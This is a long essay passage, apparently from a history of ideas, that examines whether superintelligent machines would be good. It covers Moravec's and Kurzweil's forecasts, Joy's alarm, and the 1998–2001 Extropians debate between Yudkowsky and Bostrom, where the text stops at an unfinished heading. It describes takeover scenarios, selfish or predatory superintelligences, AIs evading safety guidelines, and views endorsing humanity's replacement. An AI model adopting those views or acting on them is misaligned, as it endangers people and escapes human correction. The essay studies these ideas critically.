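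Moravec wrote that "freely compounding superintelligence" was "too dangerous for Earth". In space, these former humans would live alongside research stations whose parent companies had gone bankrupt, and he called both groups "Exes". The stations would still have their built-in laws, but the laws would rarely apply to the situations they met, and they would keep redesigning themselves with no voters to object. Exes would settle most of their conflicts by compromise or merger, but parasites would also evolve among them. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter and useful thoughts reorganised to serve someone else's goals. Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth before joining the Exes, and he compared the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under swooping birds.

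Moravec did not expect the arrangements on Earth to last. When Platt suggested that the system of built-in laws looked unstable, Moravec agreed, and said that writing those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He expected that the machines in space would eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, and he predicted that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He considered his overall projection at least 50 percent probable.

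His next book, *Robot*, explained the economics with an example from natural history, which the computer scientist Bill Joy later quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). When a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north, with only slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, wiped out almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to humans as a side effect, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while".

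Moravec did not share the belief that superintelligence will be benevolent. He expected robots on Earth to treat people well because people would have designed them to and would still control taxes. Where nobody could enforce rules, he expected some superintelligences to eat slower minds.

### The value of a good name

He nevertheless gave two reasons to hope that the machines would be decent. One was reputation. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred others, but Moravec expected Exes to have memories like those of credit bureaus, with room for billions of entries that never expire. A human swindler can move to a new town, but an Ex that cheated once would have more trouble finding partners for the rest of a potentially endless life. It would therefore have good reason to be honest, an incentive that game theorists had already studied in repeated dealings between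 the same players.

Moravec also argued that nobody, however intelligent, can foresee all the consequences of changing their own basic character, so a prudent Ex would keep its tested principles in a "constitution" that it rarely altered. Exes that had been companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and those that had been human would probably stay decent. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. But he also thought that Darwinian selection would determine which constitutions spread, and that nobody could predict the long-term effects of traits such as aggressiveness and generosity.

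Concern for reputation protects those whom others want to deal with. A bank with a perfect record with other banks can evict a tenant who falls behind on the rent, and those banks will still lend to it. Humans would benefit only if Exes judged one another by how they treated beings with little to offer, and nothing in Moravec's forecast suggests that they would. He did imagine some humans negotiating good terms before an Ex absorbed them, like students meeting company recruiters or "Faust soliciting bids for his soul", but those humans would have something to sell. An Ex that was honest only to protect its reputation would also, like Kant's devils, have no reason to stay honest once it could cheat safely.

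### From kind machines to worthy heirs

Moravec's other reason was that the machines would be our children. They would "share our goals and values", he wrote in a passage of *Robot* (1999) quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). The publisher's summary of *Robot* adds that we will want the machines to outdistance us because they are our children. A reader can accept either claim without the other, since the first is a prediction about what the machines will value and the second is about how we should feel about being surpassed.

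Platt spells out the analogy behind this prediction. Machines will develop from the programs we give them as a child develops from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many of our priorities. But a machine starts with only what its designers manage to put in, whereas a child shares its parents' evolved emotions and spends years in their care. Moravec also expected the machines to rewrite themselves over and over, and shared ancestry gives little protection after enough changes, as shown by the fact that humans eat fish despite descending from them.

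Moravec defended the second claim when Platt remarked that the machines would bring about our demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. Children, however, normally let their parents live out their lives. Machines that took over and ended humanity early, even painlessly, would have treated us dreadfully, though they could still be worthy heirs.

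Moravec mostly cared about the second question. The 1994 talk describes intelligent machines as, depending on one's point of view, "a worthy successor" to humanity or humanity itself transformed. Asked why anyone should want this, he told Platt that we have played out most of the interesting situations in "the same old human soap opera", and that minds without our limits would have far better stories. Later advocates of AI as humanity's successor have judged the future by similar standards. He offered humans the consolation that the machines would take an interest in us as their origin and might re-create our whole civilization in a simulation, since this would take very little of their resources. *Robot* suggests that we may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

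Some of his readers were appalled. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on his ideas. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports this comparison but no argument for it. It is unfair to Moravec's intentions, because he proposed harming nobody and wanted to give everyone a lifelong pension. It has more force on the question about heirs, because anyone who accepts that a superior kind of being may properly replace an inferior kind has given up the main reason for objecting when someone else decides which kinds are superior.

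Moravec could answer that nobody would force the change on anyone, since people would keep buying better robots. He told Platt that he only wanted to give people a choice. But in the same interview he said that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people", and that those who disliked it would get used to it. Both statements could be true if individuals bought the robots freely but their purchases together produced a result nobody had voted for.

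Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." Surgeons already replace some worn-out organs, and he expected engineers eventually to replace every part of the brain as well, so that people would gradually turn themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children". If these mind-children thought a million times faster than we do, half a minute would seem to them as long as a year.

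Minsky asked what such children should know, how many of them we should make, and "who should decide their attributes?", but he did not say that they would be good. He saw their character as something for people to choose, and he thought that no popular ethical system was ready to guide the choice. He also noticed that few people shared his hopes. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends could think of uses for many centuries.

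### Kurzweil's ascending evolution

Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, shared Moravec's timetable but expected a happier outcome. His central idea is the "law of accelerating returns", which states that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces better tools for making the next. He set out the mathematics in an exchange with the philosopher Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

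V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, because each grows in proportion to its own size. Kurzweil thought the real growth was even faster, because computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2002.

These equations don't represent what anyone uses the computers for. To get from more intelligence to more goodness, Kurzweil needs a separate claim about the direction of evolution, which he makes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He writes that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty and creativity, and towards more love and other subtle qualities. Because religions describe God as having all of these without limit, he concludes that evolution moves towards God but never gets there.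 Unlike Teilhard, who needed God to draw minds together in love, Kurzweil expected evolution to produce the love by itself.

Biology only partly supports this claim. Natural selection produced parental love, because parents who cared for their young left more descendants, but it also produced parasites such as tapeworms for the same kind of reason. Moravec applied evolutionary theory to superintelligent machines and predicted that some of them would be parasites and predators.

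Kurzweil had better evidence of moral progress in human history. In a 2014 essay for Time, he cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds over six centuries, and the murder rate by a factor of tens. If these figures are right, people can become much less violent as their knowledge and technology improve. But those people had roughly equal abilities and increasingly lived under governments that punished violence, so the trend is weak evidence of how a mind that no government could punish would behave.

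Kurzweil (2002) recalled that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers, but his later books discuss them at length. According to Joy, he put humanity's prospects of survival at only "a better than even chance", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. In *Time* he recommended giving each AI program a clearly defined mission and encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA. He thought these guidelines had worked very well for 39 years. Unlike bacteria, however, a superintelligence could read safety guidelines and look for ways around them.

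Kurzweil was franker in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* (2017). He said that no subroutine would keep AI benign, because "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable". His strategy was for people to practise the values they wanted to see in the future, since the machines would emerge from our civilization, and he admitted that this was "not fool-proof". In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his old dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and devotes a chapter to peril. He distinguishes three kinds of danger: people misuse AI, its designers specify the wrong goal, or training fails to instil the right one. The last two suggest that he does not think intelligence guarantees goodness.

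### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil was confident mainly because he expected humans to merge with machines, which would leave no separate machines to fear. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, described the coming change as a merger between human and machine intelligence. He told Thompson that AI would enhance us rather than displace us, and that the society of the future was not "some invasion from Mars". He thought the merger had already begun with smartphones, which he called "brain extenders". Later devices would go inside the body and link the brain to an artificial version of its outer layer, the neocortex, simulated on computers elsewhere. He considered the distinction between devices inside and outside the body arbitrary.

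If it is arbitrary, then owning a phone already counts as a small merger, and this merger does not necessarily protect the owner. The phone extends her memory, but it also runs software that other people wrote for their own purposes. Moving the phone closer to her, or even into her skull, would not make that software serve her. The merger helps her only if the machine part works towards her goals.

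The difficulty becomes more serious as the machine part grows. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, predicted an "intimate merger" between our species and the technological evolution it had started, but he called this only the precursor to the Singularity. Machine intelligence would then redesign itself too quickly for unenhanced humans to follow. According to *The Singularity Is Near*, the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, so human neurons would do only about a billionth of the total thinking.

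Suppose a woman links her brain to such a system. At first she decides what she wants and the system finds ways to get it. After some years it does a million times as much thinking as her neurons do. If it still serves her goals, that is because its designers solved the same problem that the designers of a separate machine face. If it has acquired goals of its own, she has become a small part of something with different goals, and giving the whole thing her name does not help her. Her own goals might also drift a little with each upgrade, and she might approve of every change at the time. The person at the end might then care about nothing she had cared about at the start, even though there was no single moment at which a stranger replaced her.

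A defender of merging could argue from the human brain, where a small part evidently sets goals for a much more intelligent one. People use the large cortex much of the time to act on hunger, fear and affection, which depend heavily on older, simpler structures deeper in the brain. But these parts evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, and the arrangement still fails to serve reproduction whenever people use contraception. Engineers would have a few decades to build a comparable arrangement between parts that differ far more in ability.

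Merging also does nothing for people who refuse it or cannot afford it. Kurzweil replied to worries about cost that billions of people already had smartphones. His *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicts that by 2099 people who go without neural implants will be unable to converse meaningfully with people who have them. Merged humans might also be cruel. Kurzweil accepted in *Time* that there would still be conflicts between groups of people "each enhanced by AI", and Moravec had thought enhanced people so dangerous that he wanted to banish them from the planet.

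### Joy's alarm and More's warning

Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and was alarmed by the part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that he got from him. Joy asked what the chances were that we would still be ourselves, or even human, if we downloaded ourselves into our technology. He thought it much more likely that a robot's existence would be unlike ours in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

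He gave little argument for this beyond his own sense of what was likely. His career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, supported the more modest conclusion that people overestimate their ability to design things. Calling the machines our children does not make errors in the code that defines their values any less likely.

When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But gradual change also makes it harder for people to notice when they should stop, and Joy was not reassured. A passage in Kurzweil's book had disturbed him. It described how people, without ever deciding to hand over power and without machines seizing it, might come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy was dismayed to find on the next page that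 the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but he still saw merit in the reasoning.

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. Moravec answered him at a public panel, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because they require no rare materials and any company that uses them gains on its competitors. He argued that societies would develop defences against misuse, as organisms developed immune systems, and that a thousand times as many people would work on curing a new disease as had worked on creating it. This hope is reasonable when the defenders have far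 more resources and intelligence than the attacker, but a hostile superintelligence would be more intelligent than the defenders.

Despite his criticism, More, a leading transhumanist, wanted much the same future as Kurzweil. He hoped that technology would free people from ageing and from the limits of their minds. In the 2002 exchange, he used the name "Moravec's Singularity" for a scenario in which AI races ahead and "humans have no guaranteed place". In its happier versions, the machines benevolently upload humans to raise them to the machines' level. More preferred to picture a "surge", a rapid but continuous change in which people improve themselves in stages and at different speeds. He thought this likely but not inevitable, and said that it would take hard work, wisdom and luck.

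He also worried that such forecasts could lead people to treat the Singularity as a form of salvation, arriving on a certain date through other people's work, and to stop feeling responsible for the future. More called such people "Passive Singularitarians" and compared their hope to the Christian belief in the Rapture. He had already met life-extension advocates who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time.

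Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but suggested that the longing for salvation might not be irrational, since perhaps humans have it in order to anticipate the Singularity. He also thought it essentially impossible to halt technological progress, and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. More had said that human values would have to steer the technology. That would be hard if ethics and law had as little effect as Kurzweil thought, and there would be no need for it if progress were already leading towards love.

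## Yudkowsky against Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, 1998 to 2001

Moravec and Kurzweil reached the public through books and magazines. Their most committed readers argued by email on the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute ran from the early 1990s. Max More had cofounded the institute, which he and Vita-More describe as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. Contributors to the list included the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Nick Bostrom, then a 25-year-old philosopher at the London School of Economics.

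In December 1998 Bostrom began a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 19-year-old who was writing a plan to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would find out what is right and do it, so people should build one quickly and leave its goals alone. He later became the best-known critic of this view.

### Whether to leave morality to the machine

Yudkowsky distrusted human goals because they had evolved by helping our ancestors reproduce. On 2 December, he told another member that anyone who put survival first was embracing "genetic puppet strings" (Yudkowsky, 1998). He thought goals reached by reasoning might correspond to something real, just as what we see usually corresponds to physical objects. He was also in a hurry, because he expected nanotechnology to let a single person destroy the world and thought delay only added to the risk.

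Bostrom (1998) replied two days later, in a thread called *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, that this argument depended on our knowing nothing about morality. Probably everyone on the list, he said, knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we also know that it would be good for the people now alive to survive, we may have a duty to be careful. He felt fairly sure that if putting off superintelligence for one year would greatly improve everyone's chances of survival, we should wait.

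Yudkowsky answered that he did not *know* that such torture was wrong, though he thought it at least 90 percent likely that it was not right and would "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. He argued that if morality required present people to survive, a superintelligence would see this too and act on it. He granted that it would be a serious problem if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". The extra year matters only if it affects what kind of machine people build, and Yudkowsky assumed the point in dispute, that every kind would be moral. Trying it is also a poor test, because people might not survive a bad result.

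Bostrom then distinguished between knowing what is good and caring about it, a distinction central to the rest of the exchange. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it acted accordingly would depend on how much it cared. A swindler, for example, may understand why it is wrong to ruin a pensioner and do it anyway. Bostrom concluded that designers should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and tie them to a moral system that valued human survival.

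Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the designers ordered the machine to preserve humans but defined "human" too rigidly, he argued, it might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to change themselves or even relieve their boredom. He would prefer a quick death. He also thought that as the machine kept revising itself, the designers' errors would either cancel out or build up, and if they built up, nobody could say what the machine would end up doing. He therefore wanted programmers to make the machine seek correct answers rather than give it a particular set of answers.

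Yudkowsky had noticed a real danger here, one that became a main concern of later AI safety advocates. But his remedy is open to the same objection, because somebody still has to write the part of the machine that makes it care about correct answers. Dan Fabulich (1998), another member of the list, asked why a superintelligence would give up its own goals for the right ones. Any rules it used to judge its goals would be part of the system it had started with.

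On 7 December Bostrom restated his plan. People should define a moral system that placed great value on their survival and their gradual development into posthumans, and then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He expected a superintelligence to be able to work out what its makers had meant by their words. As a safeguard, one law could let humans overrule the others by democratic decision. He conceded that if the designers still got it wrong, humanity might not survive. Yudkowsky had compared the coming change to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed to climb aboard early and "get into the driver's seat".

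The two also wanted different outcomes. Bostrom thought we should make sure that the machines were kind to humans and let them transfer their minds to computers, whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky thought that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. In an email that Paul Hughes (1998) quoted, he accepted that exterminating humanity might be ethically correct and was willing to leave the decision to superintelligence. So he expected superintelligence to be good, but not necessarily good to humans. Bostrom answered that he would not vote for our own martyrdom. He argued that the universe had enough resources to spare some for a few inefficient humans, and that it was worth using a small share to keep them in case human life had great moral value after all.

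### The derivation from a blank slate

The argument resumed in February 1999, in threads about "posthuman mind control". On the 23rd Yudkowsky (1999) announced that he had a formal result: an AI would find its own goals by reasoning, whatever goals it started with. "What?!?" Bostrom replied. The next day Yudkowsky set out the steps, which in plain words are these:

1. Start a reasoning system that has no goals.
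2. Let P be the proposition that at least one goal has a value other than zero. P has some unknown probability p, so the probability that every goal is worthless is 1 − p.
3. If every goal is worthless, all choices are equally good, and this possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
4. The system can therefore act as if P were true, without having to believe it.
5. Thinking about the unknown goal is a means of achieving it, so the system now has something to do.

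Yudkowsky also concluded that humans should build a superintelligence, because it would have the best chance of discovering what is valuable and would then act on what it discovered.

Numbers make the third and fourth steps easier to check. Suppose that if anything has value, building a superintelligence is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4, and that if nothing has value, both are worth 0. The expected values are:

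Build: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

Wait: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

At p = 0.01 these come to 0.1 and 0.04, and at p = 0.9 they come to 9 and 3.6. Building has the higher value both times, as it would for any p above zero. On these assumptions, someone nearly certain that life is meaningless should make the same choice as someone nearly certain that it isn't.

The cancellation is valid, but it shows only that a case in which all options are equal cannot help anyone choose between them. If everything were worth 100 in the second case instead of 0, we would add 100(1 − p) to both sides and the ranking would stay the same. Yudkowsky pointed this out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), one of several blog posts in which he examined his old mistakes. He wrote that his younger self had thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, with meaninglessness at zero, when it really describes an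 agent's preferences among outcomes.

The conclusion that people should build depended entirely on the numbers 10 and 4, which the derivation does not supply. Bostrom (1999) objected on 25 February that if we know nothing about objective values, a search for them might itself have a "horribly negative utility". If building is worth −10 instead of 10, waiting is the better choice at every value of p. Yudkowsky had answered a similar worry in December, telling Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member, that even if life turned out to be bad, it would be good for a superintelligence to discover this and act on it, since "the correct value is served" either way. But this assumes that the machine would act on what it discovered, which Bostrom doubted.

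The derivation also does not connect the unknown goal with what people call good. If an argument made every mind that understood it start arranging matter into hexagons, we would have learned something strange about minds, but few people would infer that hexagons were morally right. In 2008 Yudkowsky recognised that he had treated what compels a mind and what is right as the same thing without noticing. He had thought of "should" as a pure compelling force, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it.

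An arbitrary mind might not care about the unknown goal. Bostrom held, much as Hume had, that an agent is rational if it does what best satisfies the preferences it already has. On this view, someone who wants above all to play the computer game *Duke Nukem* makes no error of reasoning by playing it instead of searching for objective values. Yudkowsky's blank slate also started with a disposition. A machine that compares 10p with 4p and picks the larger does so because a programmer gave it a disposition to pursue whatever is probably valuable. A machine without that disposition could calculate both numbers correctly and do nothing.

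The third step has a gap as well. If there are no objective values, people still want things, so their choices are not all equal to them. Fabulich had said in December 1998 that a person's own aims give her a direction, and that many people find their lives meaningful without looking for anything beyond those aims. Suppose that in the case without objective values, a woman counts her own death at the hands of a superintelligence as −20 and a year of waiting as 1, on the same scale as before. Building, which she expects to kill her, is now worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and waiting is worth 4p + 1(1 − p). Building is worth more at p = 0.9 (7 against 3.7), but waiting is worth more at p = 0.01 (1.03 against −19.7). Her decision now depends on how likely it is that nothing has objective value, so she can no longer ignore that possibility.

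### Whether reasoning can change a final goal

Bostrom opened the February exchange by claiming that a being with a fundamental value, his name for a final goal, by definition does not want to change it. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because he knew that evolution had produced it without regard to what was right. This example fits Bostrom's account better than Yudkowsky thought. He wanted to lose the instinct because he cared more about doing right, and that concern did not change.

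Billy Brown, another member, expected a self-modifying AI to decide eventually that some of its values needed amending. He imagined a machine that started with a rule against harming humans, extended it to all living things, concluded that killing cows was murder, and blew up McDonald's. Bostrom asked by what standard the machine would decide that its values needed to change. Three days later he wrote that people revise their lesser values in the light of more fundamental ones. He thought the fundamental ones could change too, but, with one unusual exception, not through deliberate, rational choice.

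Yudkowsky said this was simply wrong, because people switch fundamental values every time they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and then to doing what is right. Bostrom offered several explanations for such cases. Puberty changes what people want, but not through reasoning. Ideological values are often more like official policies than real motives, since few people would suffer torment and death for them. People also find conflicts among their values and settle on a compromise. He added that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do the best thing to do", which is empty.

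Yudkowsky asked in return whether fundamental values were just whatever values don't change. This was a fair question, because if Bostrom said that any value someone gave up for a reason had never been fundamental, no example could count against his claim. Socrates' doctrine that nobody knowingly does wrong has the same weakness.

Bostrom replied on 3 March with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which moves around a small two-dimensional world. It has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of that world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and chooses the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer model, RatioBotII, plans further ahead and sets itself intermediate goals. The numbers on the list are the robot's fundamental values, and better planning helps it reach states with higher numbers without changing the numbers themselves.

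Yudkowsky said that the human mind doesn't work that way, because people hold their purposes much as they hold other beliefs and can drop them when the justification fails. Bostrom agreed about humans. But anyone who says that intelligence guarantees goodness has to show that a superintelligent RatioBot is impossible, and an observation about human psychology can't show that. At most, it could support the claim that machines with minds like ours would tend to be good.

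Yudkowsky also asked whether Bostrom believed his own values were *true*. Bostrom had said he wanted everyone to have the chance to be healthy and happy, live as long as they liked and explore new forms of existence, with some preference for the people he loved. Bostrom answered that he did not understand the question. Yudkowsky thought a goal could be mistaken in the way a belief can, and Bostrom did not, so each found the other's position puzzling.

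On 25 February Yudkowsky had gone further and argued that an AI needs no initial goals. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems, because their choices would follow from their knowledge and methods of reasoning. Bostrom replied that goals are part of what we mean by intelligent action. A military commander may be unemotional, but to act intelligently he has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. If Bostrom was right, a superintelligent agent must have some goal, though we can't tell from this which one. In his email, which set objective morality aside for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky came close to conceding that it could be almost any goal. He wrote that an AI might serve joy or intelligence, or believe whatever its programmers told it, depending on its design and knowledge.

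On 24 February Bostrom had made the most practical proposal, which was to give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and let them revise their goals once they were intelligent enough to do so safely. If an objective morality existed, they would discover it and correct any mistake in their goals, and if it didn't, humans would still have some protection. People could adopt this plan without first settling whether moral truth exists, but nobody in 1999 knew how to build respect for human rights into a machine. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with the proposal as an outcome of the debate, although he feared that a machine might go insane if its built-in goals conflicted with those it worked out for itself.

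### More and den Otter on selfish superintelligence

A member who signed himself den Otter thought that a superintelligence would be selfish, rather than good or indifferent. He believed that altruism and honour had evolved because they made weak creatures cooperate. He expected a machine that no longer needed anyone to discard these traits, treat humans as "annoying microbes" and try to control everything.

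More (1999) replied on 28 July that, by the same reasoning, we should keep children ignorant so that they could never compete with us. He would welcome a richer and better educated Africa, because it would produce more ideas and goods for everyone. He thought even ultraintelligent beings would gain from trade, and that humans who uploaded themselves would give a superintelligence more trading partners.

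Den Otter (1999) answered that this holds only up to a certain level of power. He argued that an immortal being that can expand its own mind has no use for partners, because it can build more computing capacity whenever it gets stuck. Other superintelligences would use up resources and might attack it, so it would be better off without them. Den Otter's argument was stronger here, because the people of Africa can make things that others cannot easily make for themselves, whereas a superintelligence might be able to make everything. More conceded that some superintelligences might want to wipe us out. Both men wanted people to enhance their own minds before building independent machine minds, so that they could deal with the machines from a position of strength.

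Den Otter still had not shown that the machine would be selfish. In September Yudkowsky pointed out that den Otter dismissed every human motive as an arbitrary product of evolution except selfishness, which evolution had also produced. Den Otter hoped to upload himself and become a superintelligence with his desires intact. Yudkowsky argued that if any of den Otter's motives could survive that change, engineers could use the same method to build a reliably benevolent superintelligence. This was a strong reply, but it also created a problem for Yudkowsky's own position, because if final goals can survive a great increase in intelligence, somebody has to choose good ones.

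### From fallback plan to Friendly AI

By March 2000 Yudkowsky had a plan in case he was wrong. In a thread called *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* he wrote that if minds did not converge on a single ultimate goal, it should be possible to build one that simply carried out a set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do". It would let den Otter upload and upgrade himself but stop him from harming others. Yudkowsky called it a "Sysop Mind", after the system operators who run computer networks. Den Otter (2000) agreed that they were now disputing whether a selfish person would do better to upload himself or to help design the Sysop. The plan, whose instructions applied unless the machine found something better to do, was close to Bostrom's suggestion of the year before.

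That year Yudkowsky cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which published his book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. The machine he described would have Friendliness as its highest goal and would value its own improvement only as a means to that goal. It would treat what its programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence that might contain errors, rather than as a final definition. In 1998 Yudkowsky had asked Bostrom what would happen if the designers got the values wrong, and he now intended the machine to help them find such mistakes.

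According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky had still not given up his old belief. He regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. Even in 2002 he thought the original plan might have worked. He later thought this gradual retreat had been a mistake, because each small change of opinion let him repair his arguments when he should have started again.

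Another retrospective post, *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), dates Yudkowsky's first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer a machine not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather not die whether or not life had meaning. Such people had a reason to oppose his project, and he wanted to be able to answer them. Once he tried to work out how to write morality into a machine, he could no longer rely on a mysterious "rightness". Fabulich had raised essentially the same doubt in December 1998.

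The emails support this date, since the Sysop proposal appears in March 2000. They also show Yudkowsky offering it to an opponent who openly put his own survival first, while the later account credits thoughts about a friend. Both could have influenced him. By December 2004, Yudkowsky was calling his belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" a mistake. He said that month that he would have made it even if nobody on the Extropians list had challenged him, and he traced it to adults who had repeatedly told him as a child that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He tells this story at more length in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008).

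In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky dates his argument to 1997, but warns that memory is fallible and that rereading his old writings would be too painful. In his emails as a teenager, he was more cautious than he later remembered. In his 2008 posts, he recalled believing that any superintelligence would automatically do right and seeing no danger in any progress towards one. But in 1998 he wrote that he hoped and prayed that the machine's goals would converge on the correct answers, and admitted that he could be wrong. In February 1999 he said that he did not intend to let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human intelligence wipe humanity out. The emails are better evidence of what he believed, but his own recollections are almost the only evidence of why he changed his mind.

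Bostrom developed his side of the exchange in his 2003 and 2012 papers. By 2016 Yudkowsky was arguing for much the same position. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several statements about AI risk Caplan denied. The first statement included the claims that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the claim about moral internalism too full of jargon to judge. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel remarks that they seem to regard our destruction by a superintelligent machine as almost certain.

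## The case from cooperation and empathy

While Yudkowsky was giving up his old belief, other people who hoped to build thinking machines, or to live alongside them, kept defending milder versions of it. Some argued that treating others well is in one's own interest, and others that a mind able to understand everyone would care about everyone. They rarely appealed to a moral truth that the machine would discover. Most still wanted engineers to build in good motives, in case intelligence alone did not produce them.

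### Better because smarter

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI* (2007), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall based his optimism on human history. Forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have essentially the same genes but live mostly at peace in societies that span a continent. Hall inferred that our ideas must have improved, and that we have become better mostly because we have become smarter. He thought machines built entirely from human ideas, without our animal inheritance, could improve further.

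Hall added that career criminals tend to have low IQs and that lawless countries are poor. According to World Bank figures from 2006, wealth per head was about $439,000 in rich countries and $7,500 in poor ones. Education, skills and institutions such as the rule of law made up about $353,000 of the rich countries' figure. He concluded that cheating benefits the cheater only in the very short term, and that smarter people are more likely to see this.

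From the figures, honest societies appear to be richer than dishonest ones, but an embezzler in a rich country benefits from both its institutions and the stolen money. Hall's history is also about knowledge that whole societies accumulated. If our genes have hardly changed, individual brains are probably not much better than they were, and the gains came from institutions such as courts and police, which work because no citizen can overpower all the others.

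Hall had further reasons to expect machines to behave well. He argued that children are born ready for the harshest surroundings and have to grow out of the selfishness this requires, whereas a machine could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to. Designers could leave out the deference to authority that Stanley Milgram demonstrated in 1963, when ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. A machine that might live forever would also have an endless future to lose if others caught it cheating.

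Hall's most specific argument comes from economics. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. You both gain even though you are faster at making both, so Hall expected machines to keep trading with us however productive they became.

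This calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, but not with robbery. Trading with Joe saves you half an hour a day. If turning his house into a second workshop would save you two hours, you would gain more by evicting him, unless he could resist, the police would stop you, or you thought it was wrong.

Hall partly saw the problem. In a passage headed "The Bad News", he wrote that machines might differ in ability much more than people do, and that this could cancel the evolutionary pressure towards helping those who help you. He expected companies to build selfish machines and armies to build equally disturbing ones. He wanted designers to give machines a conscience, and called an AI without one a "superhuman psychopath", but he thought somebody would almost certainly build one. He expected machines to take about a decade to go from general intelligence to abilities far beyond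 ours, so no single machine would suddenly take control. Even in his hopeful forecast, machines that became more honest and caring than we are might refuse to deal with us, and he wrote that we would deserve it.

### Ethics as an attractor

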